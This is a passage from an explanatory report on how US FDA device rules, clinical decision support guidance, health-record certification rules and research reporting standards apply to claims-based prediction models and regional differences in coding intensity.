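In the United States, the FDA can require evidence about a model only if the model counts as a medical device, and many models that use claims data don't. The FDA's *Step 2*, part of an online guide for software makers, quotes the law's exclusion for administrative support of a healthcare facility. The exclusion covers analyzing past claims to predict use of care or cost-effectiveness, as well as "population health management". An insurer isn't a healthcare facility, but software that only forecasts an insurer's spending probably isn't a device either, because it doesn't diagnose or treat anyone.

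Software that advises doctors can also escape regulation. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's final, non-binding guidance on where the line falls. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of it, sets out four conditions, all of which the software has to meet:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses.
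- It supports a health professional's decisions or gives the professional recommendations.
- The professional can review the reasons for a recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

A model might read claims and give a doctor a list of patients who may have undiagnosed heart failure. It would use no images or signals, and it would advise a professional. The FDA would normally regard a single specific diagnostic output as more than a recommendation, but it doesn't intend to enforce device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA's examples of such software include a tool that predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA still oversees a version that predicts a heart problem within 24 hours.

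If the same model sent its recommendations directly to patients, it would be a device. An insurer that mails the invitations might argue that it is doing population health management. None of the examples in the guidance uses insurance claims, so it is uncertain whether the insurer's model would be a device.

The condition that doctors be able to review the software's reasons is the most relevant to coding intensity. The FDA recommends describing the development data, including the sites that supplied them, well enough for doctors to judge whether they represent their own patients. One of its examples is software trained on 100,000 mammography cases from ten sites, which remains a device partly because doctors can't see how the cases were distributed among the sites. A developer could follow this advice by listing the regions in the training data without comparing the model's performance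 between them. The FDA also recommends alerting doctors to missing inputs, which a claims-based model can't easily do because claims don't mark what is missing.

The FDA has recently paid more attention to how software that counts as a medical device performs in use, but its recent documents create no general duty to test across regions. Its request for comment of 30 September 2025 (date from Covington, *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025) lists changes in clinical practice and data inputs among the causes of declining performance. The FDA states that the request is for discussion and sets no regulatory expectations. In August 2026 the FDA again sought views on monitoring products after they reach the market, in a discussion paper on generative AI devices (FDA, 2026).

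The FDA issued its broader guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime as a draft in January 2025. It has put the final version on the lower-priority "B-list" of its planned guidance. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027.

The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans in which a developer describes future changes to a device in advance, along with how it will check them, and can then make them without a new application each time. A developer could include regional recalibration in its plan and commit to using anchor outcomes for it. But the plan is optional, and a developer could instead use one to propose recalibrating the model to local codes.

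FDA reviewers could ask the maker of a particular device how it performs in regions with low coding intensity, but no general FDA rule or guidance requires the maker to find out beforehand.

### Health-record certification and research standards

HTI-1, a US rule on certifying electronic health-record systems that was finalized in December 2023, required companies that supply predictive tools with certified systems to give users information about each tool from January 2025. This included the origin of the training data, how relevant the data are to the place of use, and the results of any external validation. The rule didn't require testing, and a company could state that some of the information wasn't available. In December 2025 the responsible federal office proposed removing these disclosure requirements. They apply to makers of health-record software, so an insurer running a model on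 its own claims system would normally fall outside them.

Research standards go into more detail but have no legal force. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a checklist for reporting studies of prediction models. It covers how researchers defined and assessed the outcome, and how they handled differences in performance between clusters such as hospitals or countries. It requires results for separate clusters only if the researchers examined them. Researchers who never looked at regions can therefore follow the checklist completely, although the omission is easier to spot if a journal enforces the checklist.

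PROBAST+AI, from 2025, is a tool for judging the quality and risk of bias of such studies. One criterion is whether the researchers defined and determined the outcome similarly for everyone. A strict reviewer could mark down almost any multi-region claims study on this point, because the same code can reflect a specialist's examination in one place and a quick note in another. A more lenient reviewer could accept using the same list of codes for everyone as sufficient. The tool doesn't mention coding intensity, so the result depends on whether the reviewer knows about it.
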